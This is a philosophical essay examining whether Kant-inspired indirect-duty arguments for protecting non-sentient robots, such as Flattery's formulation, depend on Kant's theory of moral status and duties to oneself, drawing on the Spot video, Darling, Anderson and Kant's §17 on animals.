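# Whether indirect-duty arguments for robot rights need a Kantian foundation

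## The argument that robots should be protected for our sake

According to indirect-duty arguments for robot rights, people should treat certain robots well even if those robots feel nothing, because cruelty to them makes people worse towards one another. This reasoning comes from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who applied it to animals. Over the past two decades, some technology ethicists have applied it to machines that look and move like living things. Most of them seem not to accept the theory Kant derived it from, under which people can owe duties only to rational beings. It is an open question whether the argument still works without that theory.

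In February 2015 Boston Dynamics, a robotics company then owned by Google, posted a video of Spot, a 160-pound four-legged robot. In the video, employees kick Spot in the side to show how hard it is to knock over, and it staggers but stays up. CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) collected the reactions. People on Reddit called the video "rude", and one of them expected to feel "a twinge of guilt" after kicking Spot, even though he or she knew it was not sentient. The animal-rights group PETA said it would lose no sleep over the incident, but thought that most reasonable people dislike even the idea of such violence. In 2004 The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* had already described similar unease in a Massachusetts woman who felt guilty that her robot dog got less playtime than her other two animals, and who then could not bring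 herself to sell it for $850.

The outcry over Spot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who comment on a video tend to be those it upset. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, showed 160 paid volunteers one video each. Some saw Spot performing a task such as opening a door, and others saw a person mistreating Spot while it tried to do something. The rest saw a humanoid robot called Atlas, with or without mistreatment, or a robot vacuum cleaner. Viewers who saw Spot mistreated rated it no more deserving of compassion and protection than viewers who saw it left alone, though mistreatment did raise these ratings for Atlas. Those who saw Spot mistreated rated the person's conduct 3.91 on average, close to the midpoint of a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right). The study can't settle much with about thirty people per video, and the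 videos show engineers testing a product, which gives viewers an innocent explanation for the blows.

A cleaner case takes that reason away. A man alone at home beats a lifelike robot dog. He owns it, and he knows that it feels nothing. No animal suffers, no neighbour loses any property, and nobody watches and goes away upset. Nor is the man gambling on whether the thing can feel. If he does something wrong, the wrong has to lie in what the beating makes him likelier to do to other people, or else in what it makes of him or shows about him. (Call this the private case.)

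Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told CNN that kicking the robot dog Spot is unethical only if it can feel pain, an answer reprinted in Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015). He cautioned, however, that many philosophers have thought that animals are clockwork and that we must be kind to them anyway.

### Being wronged, and being a reason for someone else's duty

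Both of Sharkey's remarks can be true, but only if a duty *about* a thing is different from a duty *to* it.

A being has *moral status* if it counts morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. Someone who smashes a child's bicycle wrongs the child, who has moral status, but not the bicycle, which has none. A *direct duty* is one that a person owes to the being his conduct affects, such as a driver's duty to a cyclist not to hit her. An *indirect duty* governs how a person treats one thing, but he owes it to someone else or to himself. For example, a house-sitter who has promised to water the plants owes this to the householder, not to the plants.

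Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status. Many say it is *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A dog feels pain when it steps on a thorn, whereas a smoke alarm detects smoke without feeling anything. Kant said it is *rational agency*, the capacity to set ends and to act on principles that one gives oneself through reason. A woman exercises it when she keeps an inconvenient promise because she judges that promises bind her. The Prindle Institute (2017), an ethics centre, describes sentience as the simpler of these capacities and Kant's autonomy as the more complex. On Kant's view, a dog lacks rational agency because it cannot reason its way to a principle. People owe the dog direct duties if moral status depends on sentience, but if it depends on rational agency, any duty to be gentle with the dog must be owed to somebody else.

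### Three positions on robot rights

In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (online 2023, print 2024), the philosopher Tobias Flattery describes a debate with three sides. He uses "rights" loosely to mean any protection that a society gives a being by law or settled custom.

Optimists think robots may one day be sentient and would then deserve protection for their own sake. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, ties moral status to having interests and works out what would follow if robots came to have moral status. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that some possible AIs would deserve roughly the same moral consideration as human beings. They leave open which differences between beings are morally relevant, so readers who base moral status on reason rather than sentience can also accept the argument.

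Pessimists think that robots will never feel anything, or not in any future worth planning for, and conclude that robots have no claim to protection. Bryson (2010) comes close to this view. She argues that people design, make and own robots, and ought to think of them as servants. On Flattery's reading, she also fears that treating robots like humans would draw care and money away from humans. But she grants that someone might build a robot that suffers, and she advises designers to avoid building one that people could own.

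Optimists and pessimists agree that sentience would be a good reason to give a robot rights, but they disagree about whether any robot will be sentient. Flattery does not expect this dispute to end soon, because it depends on hard questions about the nature of minds.

Defenders of the remaining position agree with the pessimists that robots cannot feel, or at least argue as if this were so, but reject what the pessimists infer from it. They say we should protect some robots anyway, for the sake of human beings. This position is attractive in practice because a legislature that waited for agreement about machine consciousness might wait forever, whereas researchers could in principle measure how robots affect people.

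In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) object to deciding who has moral standing by checking for a property such as rationality, sentience or species membership, and look to relations instead. Flattery sets this view aside, and for his purpose he is right to. The indirect argument starts from a premise that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject, that robots have no moral status because they lack some inner property.

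### From dogs to robots

Kant held that a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people. Flattery lists nearly twenty authors and teams who have extended this reasoning to robots, at least tentatively. The best known is Kate Darling of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) asked whether our habit of projecting emotions onto robot companions could lead to limited legal protection for them, modelled on laws against animal abuse. She presented the paper at a conference in 2012 and published it in a book in 2016.

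Her project began as a descriptive analysis rather than a moral argument. The early abstract, which the blog post *Silicon Rights* (2012) reproduces under a title that still included "Legal Rights", describes it that way and offers it as a basis for a later discussion of what ought to be done. People protect the animals they care about and may come to want the same for robots, and the law could accommodate them. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, a short version for IEEE Spectrum, she suggested that moral consideration of robots may depend more on our feelings than on anything inside the machines. All of this could be correct as a forecast without settling whether people *should* protect robots.

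Darling's reason why robots should be protected comes from Kant. In the 2016 version, which Flattery quotes, she says that on the Kantian argument for preventing cruelty to animals, our actions towards non-humans "reflect our morality", and if we treat animals inhumanely, "we become inhumane persons". She adds that this "logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions."

That passage contains two separate claims. Cruelty that *reflects* a man's morality is a symptom of something already wrong with him, while cruelty that makes him *become* inhumane is a cause. Both ideas also appear in *Kate Darling on robot ethics*, Zuckerman's (2013) notes on one of her talks. Darling cited Kant on the man who grows hard through cruelty, then mentioned that some American states look into possible child abuse when someone reports animal abuse in a household. She asked whether we should treat the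 abuse of robots as evidence of deeper trouble. Perhaps we should, but such evidence is a reason to watch the man, not to protect the robot. If beating the robot is only a symptom, stopping it makes his family no safer, so the argument for protection works only if the beating is a cause.

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, came to Kant through Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require robots to obey human orders, and in his story "The Bicentennial Man" bullies order the robot Andrew to take off his clothes and dismantle himself. In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, Anderson argues that the Three Laws are immoral because a robot like Andrew has most or all of what philosophers have required for moral standing. She also argues that programming the Laws into lesser machines that have no moral standing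 would be a problem.

That further claim needs support from something other than the machine, and in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011) she finds it in Kant. In the passage that Flattery quotes, she concludes from his argument that ethical laws must require respectful treatment even of things without moral standing "if there is any chance" that people would otherwise behave worse towards each other. She adds that the argument grows stronger the more a machine resembles a human being. But almost anything has some chance of making somebody behave worse towards others, so a rule with this condition would forbid much more than mistreating robots.

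Michael LaBossiere (2017, quoted by Flattery) argues that if Kant's reasoning can justify an "ersatz moral status" for animals, it can reasonably be thought to justify one for artificial beings as well. A being with ersatz status cannot be wronged, but people have reason to treat it in some ways as though it could. The inference is fair, but it offers no support for protecting robots to readers who deny that animals have only ersatz status, as most people who have been fond of a dog do.

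### Flattery's formulation

Flattery tidies these statements into a short argument about what he calls sentient-like robots, meaning robots that look and behave as if they were sentient. In paraphrase:

1. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become likelier to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing what makes them likelier to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

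Premise 1 is the empirical claim that habits formed on robots carry over to people. Flattery means it as a generalisation about most people, so one person who smashes robots but is gentle with people does not refute it. He concedes that he knows of no study showing a causal link, and Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) says that the evidence often fails to support this type of worry. Premise 2 is a moral claim, which Flattery assumes without argument. He takes it to state a *prima facie* obligation, which stronger reasons can override.

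Premise 1 is about what people do *regularly*, but the conclusion omits that word. Strictly, the premises support only the conclusion that people ought not to make a habit of treating such robots badly. If the man in the private case beats his robot dog once and never again, the argument as written does not apply to him.

A robot without moral status cannot be treated badly in the ordinary sense, so Flattery stipulates that "badly" covers whatever would be morally wrong if the robot *did* have moral status. But what would be wrong then depends on what moral status is. If it comes from sentience, we imagine that the robot dog can feel, and beating it counts as treating it badly. If it comes from rational agency, we have to imagine that the robot dog sets its own ends, and then keeping it on a lead or selling it to a neighbour looks about as bad as beating it. Nobody in this debate wants to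 forbid the sale of robot dogs, so defenders of the argument are evidently imagining a creature that can be hurt.

Flattery thinks that the conclusion also gives some reason for laws that go beyond property law. A man may smash the windows of his own car, but a law based on the indirect argument would forbid him to assault his own robot, just as laws against animal abuse apply regardless of who owns the animal. The argument is therefore meant to cover private violence, at least if it is habitual. Not every defender of robot protection goes that far. Flattery reports that Mamak is concerned with public violence and the discomfort it causes, and holds that private violence against robots "should not be banned".

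### Whether the argument needs Kant

While answering an objection about animal suffering, Flattery says that most technology ethicists drawn to the argument are probably not strict Kantians, and that one "need not be a strict Kantian" to defend it. He does not develop the point. His own version already departs somewhat from Kant, since one of its stated assumptions is that moral status comes from sentience. Kant would deny this, and on his theory people would owe nothing directly to a robot that could feel pain, just as they owe nothing directly to a dog.

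Flattery is right only if the argument works for someone who rejects Kant's account of who counts. Premise 1 may be open to other objections, but it does not seem to depend on Kant, because whether beating robots hardens people is a psychological question that his ethics cannot settle. Premise 2 is harder to separate from Kant, because he had a theory behind his version of it. A defender who gives up that theory must say what else makes the premise true, whether that is the harm to the people who get hurt or the kind of character one ought to have. This replacement must be strong enough to support the conclusions that defenders want. The rest of the argument, including the meaning of "badly", must not tacitly depend on Kant either.

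Whether the argument depends on Kant's theory matters most to people who think that sentience gives moral status. Someone who believes that beating a real dog wrongs the dog cannot accept the argument if it can only be derived from Kant's theory, because under that theory no one can wrong a dog. If the argument can be separated from the theory, she can hold that people owe direct duties to dogs and have only an indirect duty about robot dogs. She can also extend the argument to cover harm to real dogs. Monash Lens raises the possibility that someone who enjoys kicking a robot dog will be more likely to kick a real one. On Kant's theory, that matters only because it could lead to cruelty to humans, but she can object to it for the dog's sake as well.

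Her position is weaker in another way. If cruelty to dogs turned out to have no effect on how people treat each other, she could still object to beating a real dog because it hurts the dog. She cannot make that objection to the man who beats his robot in private. If his habits with the robot never affect another person or animal, she must either find something wrong with the beating itself or admit that he may carry on.

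## Kant's argument about animals and what it implies for robots

Kant published only one passage on how people should treat animals, §17 of the Doctrine of Virtue, the second main part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Most of his other recorded remarks on the subject come from notes that students took at his ethics lectures. Defenders of robots have taken one idea from these sources, that cruelty to animals makes people hard towards each other. For Kant, this idea was one step in an argument about who can place a person under a duty.

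### Why nobody can owe a dog anything

The argument begins in §16 and finishes in §17. In paraphrase:

1. A person has a duty to someone only if that someone's will morally constrains him.
2. Whoever constrains him must be a person, and must be someone he can meet in experience.
3. Animals are not persons, and neither are plants or minerals.
4. So people have no duties to animals. What looks like a duty *to* an animal is a duty *with regard to* the animal, which a person owes to himself.
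5. Violent and cruel treatment of animals dulls a person's shared feeling of their suffering, and this weakens a natural disposition that helps him to act morally towards other people.
6. A person has a duty to himself not to weaken that disposition.
7. So a person who treats animals cruelly violates a duty to himself.

Kant describes a duty to someone as "moral constraint by that subject's will", a phrase Cholbi (2014) quotes in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*. If a man has promised to drive his neighbour to hospital, her will constrains him because she can hold him to the promise. A dog that whines at the door also wants something from him, but for Kant wanting is not enough to impose a duty. As Baranzke (2004) explains in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, he thinks that only beings that can have obligations can impose them. Having obligations requires rational agency, so the word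 "will" already brings rational agency into the argument at step 1, before Kant mentions animals.

Rational agency enters again at step 2, because for Kant a person is a being with rational agency. Step 2 also requires that the being can be observed, a condition that comes from Kant's theory of knowledge. God and angels might have wills, but nobody can observe them, so Kant denies that people have duties to them either. A robot dog meets the observability condition, since anyone can see and touch it, but it is not a person.

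Step 3 applies the test to animals, which fail it no matter how much they feel. The philosopher Jonathan Birch observes that in Kant's ethics, people cannot have moral obligations to beings that have none themselves.

Kant accuses anyone who believes in duties to animals of an "amphiboly", a mix-up between two concepts. Sargentis (2024), in *Kant on our duties regarding animals*, defends this diagnosis and argues that Kant's theory cannot include direct duties to animals without breaking its own basic principles. On his account, people who make the mistake are right that they should be kind to the animal and wrong only about whom they owe that kindness to. Sargentis compares the mistake to an optical illusion that persists after one has seen through it. An owner who accepts Kant's argument may still feel that she has let her dog down when she forgets to feed it.

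Step 5 is a claim about human psychology and doesn't involve rational agency. But Kant needs rational agency at step 6 to explain how anyone can have a duty to himself, since it seems that he could release himself from such a duty whenever he liked. In Baranzke's reconstruction, Kant answers that a human being lays down the moral law as a rational being and is subject to it as a natural creature with desires. Kant even held that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all, since a person can recognise an obligation to others only by putting himself under it. On this theory, then, the dog's protection depends on its owner's rational agency.

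Kant's resulting rules were strict for their time. People may slaughter animals only painlessly, may not work them beyond their strength, and may not perform agonising experiments on them for mere speculation if there is another way to get the result (Camenzind, 2021, *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*). Kant also praised the philosopher Leibniz for putting a worm back on its leaf after studying it. But Camenzind points out that in Kant's theory animals' interests carry no moral weight of their own, so Leibniz was not respecting the worm.

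At the end of §16, Kant describes animals as having sensation and choice. In the *Critique of Judgment* he rejects Descartes's view that animals are machines, arguing that because their behaviour resembles ours, we can infer that they too act on representations of the world. So when he writes in §17 about sharing an animal's suffering, he means suffering that the animal really undergoes.

### The old dog in the lecture notes

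Kant's best-known example is a dog that has served its master faithfully for many years. In the lecture notes, he calls this service an analogue of merit, meaning that it resembles what earns a human servant a reward. The master should therefore keep the dog until it dies, even when it can no longer work. If he shoots it instead, he violates no duty to the dog, because the dog cannot judge, but he damages something in himself.

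It is harder to say exactly what he damages, because Kant did not write these sentences. The standard edition prints the notes of Georg Ludwig Collins, a student who attended the course in the winter of 1784–85. According to Sargentis, the notes probably go back to lectures from around 1775, since students in Königsberg could obtain an older set and copy it. Camenzind adds that Kant was sceptical of student notes, though the surviving versions agree closely on animals.

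In the notes, Kant speaks of duties *to* animals and calls them "indirect duties to humanity". Both expressions are wrong by the standards of §17. Timmermann (*When the Tail Wags the Dog*, 2005) suspects that the note-taker made a mistake, and thinks Kant probably said that indirect duties regarding animals are direct duties to oneself. Sargentis also suspects a mistake, but considers that Kant may have used "indirect" differently in the lectures, to mean that treating animals well is a means of fulfilling a duty to humanity.

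In Kant's argument about animals, "humanity" could refer to other people or to the rational nature in one's own person. The usual English wording does not settle which. In the version that Bhagratee (2024) quotes in *Question 1 (Kant)*, a student essay, the man who shoots his dog "damages in himself that humanity which it is his duty to show towards mankind." He damages himself, but the duty is owed to others. In Sargentis's Greek paraphrase, the man destroys what is noble and human within us, and the effect on his dealings with people is a further point. A defender of robot rights who quotes only the line about growing hard towards people therefore omits the damage the man does to himself.

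### Risk to others or damage to oneself

Kant's psychological claim at step 5 is that cruelty dulls a person's feeling for suffering, and that this leads the person to treat other people worse. His readers disagree about what makes cruelty to animals wrong. On the *risk reading*, it is wrong because it endangers other people.

On the *capacity reading*, cruelty to animals is wrong because it damages the cruel person's own capacity for morality, whether or not it affects anyone else. A castaway who tortures a goat and will never see another human being does wrong on this reading, but not on the risk reading, because there are no other people he could go on to harm.

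The risk reading is the traditional one. Sargentis notes that Peter Singer and Tom Regan, the best-known philosophers of animal ethics, both read Kant this way. This reading also fits a popular belief of Kant's time. In 1751 the artist William Hogarth published *Four Stages of Cruelty*, a series of engravings that Kant mentions in the lectures. Baranzke thinks Kant was repeating an old argument that Hogarth had made fashionable.

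In a passage that Timmermann quotes, the Kant scholar Allen Wood challenges this argument by imagining that torturing animals makes people kinder to each other, perhaps by giving them an outlet for aggression. Kant would then apparently have to say that we have a duty to torture puppies and kittens. Timmermann accepts that people who maltreat animals are in fact more likely to treat other people badly. But if this fact is all that makes cruelty to animals wrong, its wrongness depends on how human psychology happens to work.

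Baranzke thinks Kant had a better argument, which she finds in how he arranged his book. He placed the ban on cruelty among the perfect duties to oneself. A perfect duty rules out particular acts, such as lying, while an imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as developing his talents, and leaves him some choice about how to pursue it. Baranzke argues that Kant would have put the ban among the duties to others if it existed for their benefit, and among the imperfect duties if its purpose were self-improvement. She concludes that its real ground is the respect a person owes to the humanity in himself, and that the claim that cruelty to animals hardens people towards each other is secondary.

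The book's arrangement is good evidence about whom the duty is owed to, but weaker evidence about what violates it. In §17 Kant says that cruelty violates the duty *because* it dulls shared feeling and weakens a useful disposition. Whether cruelty has these effects is an empirical question. Camenzind says that the objection about fragile psychological claims applies only to the lectures, but §17 contains a psychological claim too. In the published text, Kant can drop only the second link, from dulled feeling to actual mistreatment of people.

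On Timmermann's own interpretation, the duty to treat animals decently still depends on the facts. He compares decent treatment of animals to writing a cheque. A man who owes money and can repay it only by cheque has to write one, but there is nothing good about writing cheques in itself. Similarly, on Kant's theory, a person treats animals decently to look after his own moral health. If neglecting animals did not harm his moral capacities, he would have no duty to treat them well. Timmermann finds this account of animals inadequate and argues that their pain has direct moral weight.

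For Sargentis, the duty regarding animals is part of a person's duty to perfect himself morally and does not rest on psychological observations. Animals fall under it because they resemble us closely enough to be suitable objects of love and sympathy. (Svoboda also bases the duty on moral perfection.) But Sargentis explains this perfection partly as staying in good moral shape, so that one is able to do one's duty. It is hard to see how cruelty could conflict with that unless it makes people less able to do their duty, which is a psychological claim.

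Kain (2010), in *Duties regarding animals*, holds that Kant's duties regarding animals involve direct concern for them because of what they are. We can have this concern and still owe the duties to ourselves. A babysitter owes it to the parents to look after their child, but she does the job badly if she thinks only about the parents and never about whether the child is hungry. If Kain is right, a person who is kind to his dog only as moral exercise has missed part of what Kant asks of him.

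Timmermann's interpretation is the closest of these to what Kant published. On this reading, the duty is to oneself, and a person violates it by damaging a capacity that he needs for morality. Most writers on robots have assumed the risk reading instead. Flattery's first premise and Anderson's condition both concern how people later treat each other. Darling's phrase about becoming "inhumane persons" would fit either reading, depending on whether being such a person is bad even if one never acts inhumanely.

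### Kantians who want more for animals

In *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (1974), Broadie and Pybus objected that Kant could derive duties concerning animals only by a questionable argument from duties to persons. Several later Kantians have agreed that animals deserve better and have revised the theory accordingly. Their revisions are worth testing on robots, because a theory that grants more to dogs might also grant more to robot dogs.

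Wood gives up the assumption that all duties are duties to persons. On his view, respect for rational nature also requires respect for parts of it, or for the conditions that make it possible, and animals have some of these. Timmermann replies that, at least for Kant, reason does not depend on these conditions, since God and angels would be rational without them. Whether robots deserve respect on Wood's view depends on which conditions count. A delivery robot has a claim to respect if perceiving its surroundings and choosing a route are enough, but not if feeling is also needed.

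Christine Korsgaard, another leading Kantian, starts from an essay in which Kant imagines the first human being telling a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for human use. She argues that animals are ends in themselves, to whom people do have duties. According to Cholbi, she reasons that human beings value their own welfare and are then rationally compelled to value the welfare of animals too. In earlier work she described a living thing as "a law to itself" because its nature is to preserve its own identity. Timmermann answers that much the same is true of a rubber ball, which returns to its round shape whenever someone kicks it. Spot, the robot that staggers when an engineer kicks it and then recovers its balance, is an even better example. Korsgaard can reply that neither the ball nor Spot is alive, but then her argument depends on being alive rather than on keeping one's shape or balance.

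Nico Müller concludes that Korsgaard's duties "towards" animals are Kant's duties regarding animals under a new name. She keeps Kant's idea that a direct duty to another requires each side to be able to constrain the other morally, and animals cannot do this. Müller also denies that she has shown these duties to be as important as duties to people. In his own Kantian theory for animals, as Sargentis describes it, he drops mutual constraint and locates the source of duty entirely in the autonomy of the person who acts. Sargentis objects that this leaves no place for Kant's idea of a community of rational beings under common laws.

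Cholbi changes Kant's theory of value. Kant thought that only the good rational will is good without condition, and that everything else is good only in the right relation to it. Money, for example, is bad in a swindler's hands. Cholbi argues that an animal's welfare fits neither category, because it is good whether or not any rational will is involved. People therefore have a direct but imperfect duty to promote it, and may weigh one animal's welfare against another's in a way that Kantians reject for human beings.

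A robot that feels nothing has no welfare, so Cholbi's theory does not protect it, and neither does Korsgaard's later argument. These philosophers have widened Kant's theory by appealing to what animals share with us as living, feeling creatures, and the robots in this debate neither live nor feel.

### Whether a robot can take the animal's place

On Kant's unrevised theory, a robot could have moral status only by being a person. Benossi and Bernecker (2024), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, argue that no robot could meet his standard for personhood, because it would have to govern itself through its own practical reason, not just make decisions that look moral. They also doubt that a robot could resemble God or an angel, whose will agrees with the moral law automatically, partly because a robot's rules can conflict. A self-driving car, for example, has to protect lives and also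 keep its passengers comfortable. If robots could be moral agents, they would be agents like us, for whom morality takes the form of duty.

If robots are not persons, they are in the same position as dogs at step 3, and any protection has to come from step 5. But step 5 is harder to apply to robots than to animals. According to §17, cruelty dulls our shared feeling of an animal's *suffering*. The robot dog yelps when the man hits it, but it does not suffer, so he has no suffering to share.

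Defenders of the robot argument can reply that sympathy responds to signs of suffering. A dog's owner can't feel its pain directly, so she responds to its yelp and limp. If a robot yelps and limps in the same way, hitting it may dull the same sympathy. Kant never had to decide whether sympathy responds to suffering or to its signs, because in animals the two normally go together. Sargentis says that feelings such as sympathy are often insensitive to the difference between humans and animals, and they might also be insensitive to the difference between animals and robots. But a man does not grow callous by staying in his seat while an actor plays a death scene. Whether ignoring signs of suffering makes someone callous seems to depend partly on what he knows about them.

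Kant's idea that animals are analogues of humanity also does not carry over easily to robots. We cannot observe what goes on inside a beaver when it builds a dam, so we reason from the likeness between its work and ours. Kant allowed this inference because he counted animals and humans as one genus, living beings. A robot is not alive, and its engineers can look up why it yelps, so they learn nothing more from the likeness between its behaviour and a dog's.

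Kant's argument that an old dog deserves a comfortable retirement does not depend on pain, but it is still hard to extend to robots. He allowed people to kill animals painlessly, so shooting the old dog is wrong mainly because it is ungrateful. A robot that has fetched an old woman's medicine for ten years has also given long service, but so has her kettle. Gratitude is a strained idea even for animals, as Sargentis points out, because Kant defines it as honouring a *person* for a kindness. To extend it to the robot and not the kettle, one would have to explain what makes the robot's service resemble loyalty. The obvious answer is that the robot looks like a dog, but that concerns its appearance, not its service.

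In the nineteenth century Arthur Schopenhauer complained that Kant had reduced animals to a "pathological phantom" on which people practise sympathy for human beings. The complaint has force because a dog is much more than a practice dummy, but it doesn't apply to a robot dog that feels nothing, which could be only that. A defender of robot rights can accept Schopenhauer's description for such robots, provided that practising on them has some effect on people's sympathy for human beings.

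### Beautiful things that feel nothing

Before discussing animals in §17, Kant says that people should not wantonly destroy beautiful things in lifeless nature, among which he counts plants and minerals. A taste for such destruction, he argues, weakens a person's ability to love something apart from its usefulness. This love is not itself moral, but it prepares people for morality. Since plants and minerals do not suffer, this passage looks like a better precedent for robots than the one on animals. Cholbi applies the phrase about love without use to animal suffering, but Kant wrote it about beautiful lifeless things, as Benossi and Bernecker recognise.

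All Kant's examples come from nature. Timmermann finds it curious that Kant never mentions an artefact that people might have a duty not to destroy. He wonders whether destroying artefacts is psychologically harmless, or whether natural things have some special value, which he thinks unlikely in a theory of indirect duty. Natural things may have been Kant's favourite examples of beauty. Or perhaps Kant left artefacts out because they have makers, whose claims would complicate the matter.

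Kant's reason does not require the beautiful thing to be natural. Someone who burns his own paintings for fun might lose the ability to love things without using them, just as someone who smashes crystals might. People make most artefacts for use, and a person who breaks a hammer was probably never inclined to love it for itself. But the Massachusetts woman who could not bear to sell her robot dog seems to have valued it apart from any use. So the passage probably applies to some artefacts, including some robots.

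Kant's passage on destroying beautiful things would, however, protect robots only within odd limits. It covers only what is beautiful, so a graceful robot dog would get the same protection as a graceful vase, and an ugly robot dog would get none. It also concerns destruction, so it would not cover a man who beats a sturdy robot without breaking it. And because Kant condemns a *propensity* to destroy, a single act might not count. Nothing in the passage depends on whether a thing looks as if it could be hurt, which is the feature that interests defenders of robots. To explain why beating a robot dog is worse than smashing a vase, they have to return to what Kant says about suffering and face the difficulties it raises.

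### A Kantian analysis of child sex robots

In *Kantianism and the Problem of Child Sex Robots*, Gordon and Nyholm apply Kantian ethics to sex robots designed to look and act like children. They chose the case because most people feel sure that something is wrong with it but find it hard to explain what. They conclude that the Kantian approach gives no clear answer.

Gordon and Nyholm first set out an argument that using child robots for sex is permissible. According to this argument, only rational and autonomous beings belong to the moral community. Child robots are neither, so they fall outside it, and using them for sex violates no direct duty. Gordon and Nyholm then consider two objections. The first is that this use may lead adults to treat real children more brutally, which is Kant's argument about animals and, they note, Darling's argument about robots. The second is that the robots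 may come to resemble children so closely that users start to see real children as objects. They think both objections are weak as they stand, because nobody knows whether these effects would occur.

Mistreating a robot could even reduce harm to people. Gordon and Nyholm report that Moen and Sterri defend a paedophile's use of a child robot to avoid harming a child. The case parallels Wood's objection about puppies and kittens, except that here some people accept the conclusion. If the wrong depends on the risk to others, and the robot reduces that risk, the indirect argument favours using it.

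Kant would have reached a verdict without any studies. He thought that all sex outside heterosexual marriage was wrong, and he called the "unnatural" use of one's sexual attributes a violation of a duty to oneself. Gordon and Nyholm set this view aside because it would also condemn masturbation and sex between men, and many modern Kantians reject it. But it shows that Kant was willing to condemn a private act with no victim. The danger is that if an act can be wrong without a victim or bad effects, it is hard to tell a real violation of a duty to oneself from something the philosopher merely finds disgusting.

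### The man and his robot dog

On the risk reading, the man who beats his robot dog in private does wrong only if the beatings make him more likely to mistreat people. If he beats it every evening for ten years and remains as gentle with his family as before, then on this reading he has done nothing wrong. He even has a reason to continue if the beatings make him gentler.

The capacity reading gives him less freedom, because he can violate a duty to himself without becoming a danger to anyone. If he winces when the robot first whimpers, but keeps hitting it until he no longer winces, he may have suppressed the feeling he would need when a child or a neighbour is hurt. In that case he has damaged a capacity that Kant says he must preserve, which would be wrong even if he were a castaway with nobody left to hurt. But if he feels nothing when it whimpers, because he knows that there is nobody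 there to feel for, the beating leaves his sympathy unchanged.

Baranzke's version forbids the man only from wantonly destroying the robot dog, because she holds that the duty to oneself requires no more than this toward things without sensation. He may still dent it, even though she treats the duty as perfect, meaning that it applies whether or not the act has bad effects. Kain's version gives the robot even less protection, because the concern Kant asks for is a response to the nature of animals, and the robot shares only their appearance.

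## Which of Kant's premises the robot argument needs

Neither premise of Flattery's argument mentions rational agency, binding wills or duties to oneself, but a premise can depend on a theory that it doesn't mention. We can better test whether the argument depends on Kant by removing his commitments one at a time and checking whether it still follows that people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

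| Commitment removed | Does the conclusion still follow? | What has to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Only rational agents have moral status | Yes | Another reason why people have moral status, such as sentience |
| Only a will that can bind us can place us under a duty | Yes | Nothing, though anyone who calls the duty indirect must still say whom people owe it to |
| We have duties to ourselves | Yes, if mistreating robots endangers other people; no, if it damages only the person who does it | A duty to the people at risk, or an account of good character |
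| Moral requirements bind whatever the results | Yes, but with exceptions where the results are harmless or good | A way of weighing results, or a general rule that people adopt because of its results |
| Sympathy grows with use and fades with disuse | No | Some other link between conduct towards robots and people or character |

Kant claims that rational agents have moral status and that nothing else does. The robot argument needs only the first claim. Someone who objects to beating robots because it makes people more likely to hit their neighbours must think that the neighbours have moral status, but she can think that dogs have it too. She doesn't even need to deny that robots have it. If they did, beating them might still harden people, and the argument would merely be superfluous, because there would already be a direct reason not to beat them.

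Sebo (2005) argues in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals* that Kantians have their own reason to give up the second part. If only rational nature has moral status, he says, people owe each other direct duties only about their reason. Cutting off a woman's arm would then violate no direct duty, because she could still reason, but giving her an anaesthetic before surgery would violate one. Sebo finds this absurd and concludes that the ban on assault protects a creature's desire not to be hurt, which animals also have. A Kantian could reply that cutting off her arm against her will overrides her choices and so does violate a direct duty about her reason. Even if Sebo is right, his amendment would not protect a robot that has no desires.

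Kant's condition about wills concerns whom people owe their duties to, while Flattery's second premise concerns only what people ought to avoid. A lorry driver ought not to drive after twenty hours awake, whether he owes this to the other drivers, to his employer or to nobody in particular. Without the condition, people could owe duties to beings that lack wills, but a robot would still need some feature that makes it count morally before anyone owed it a duty.

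Without duties to oneself, the conclusion still holds on the risk reading of Kant, because the duty can be owed to the people in danger instead. On the capacity reading, the man who beats his robot dog does wrong only because he damages something in himself. If he has no duties to himself and never becomes a danger to anyone, a defender can criticise him only for not being the kind of person he should be.

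Kant also held that good results do not excuse a breach of duty. Flattery's argument does not use this idea. His second premise is about what makes bad treatment more likely, and he allows stronger reasons to override it. Without Kant, a defender's position is less firm, because a man who stays gentle after the beatings, or becomes gentler, can claim an exemption. She can recover some of that firmness by defending, on the basis of its results, a general rule that applies to everyone, as the law on drink-driving applies even to a man who drives well after three pints.

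Of Kant's premises, the robot argument needs only the psychological claim that sympathy fades with disuse. If practice had no effect on sympathy, a man could beat robots every day and treat people exactly as before. A defender would then need another link between violence to robots and harm to people, for example that children copy the violence they see. The psychological claim is independent of Kant's moral theory, since people with quite different theories have believed it and a Kantian could doubt it.

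### What every version has to keep

Three claims remain however much of Kant a defender removes:

- People have moral status.
- If an act makes someone likelier to wrong people, that counts against the act.
- Conduct towards robots is linked to how people behave towards each other, or to their character.

A version based on character may use the second claim only indirectly, to explain why callousness is a defect. It could instead rely on the view that callousness is bad even in someone who will never meet another person, but then it would no longer be Flattery's argument.

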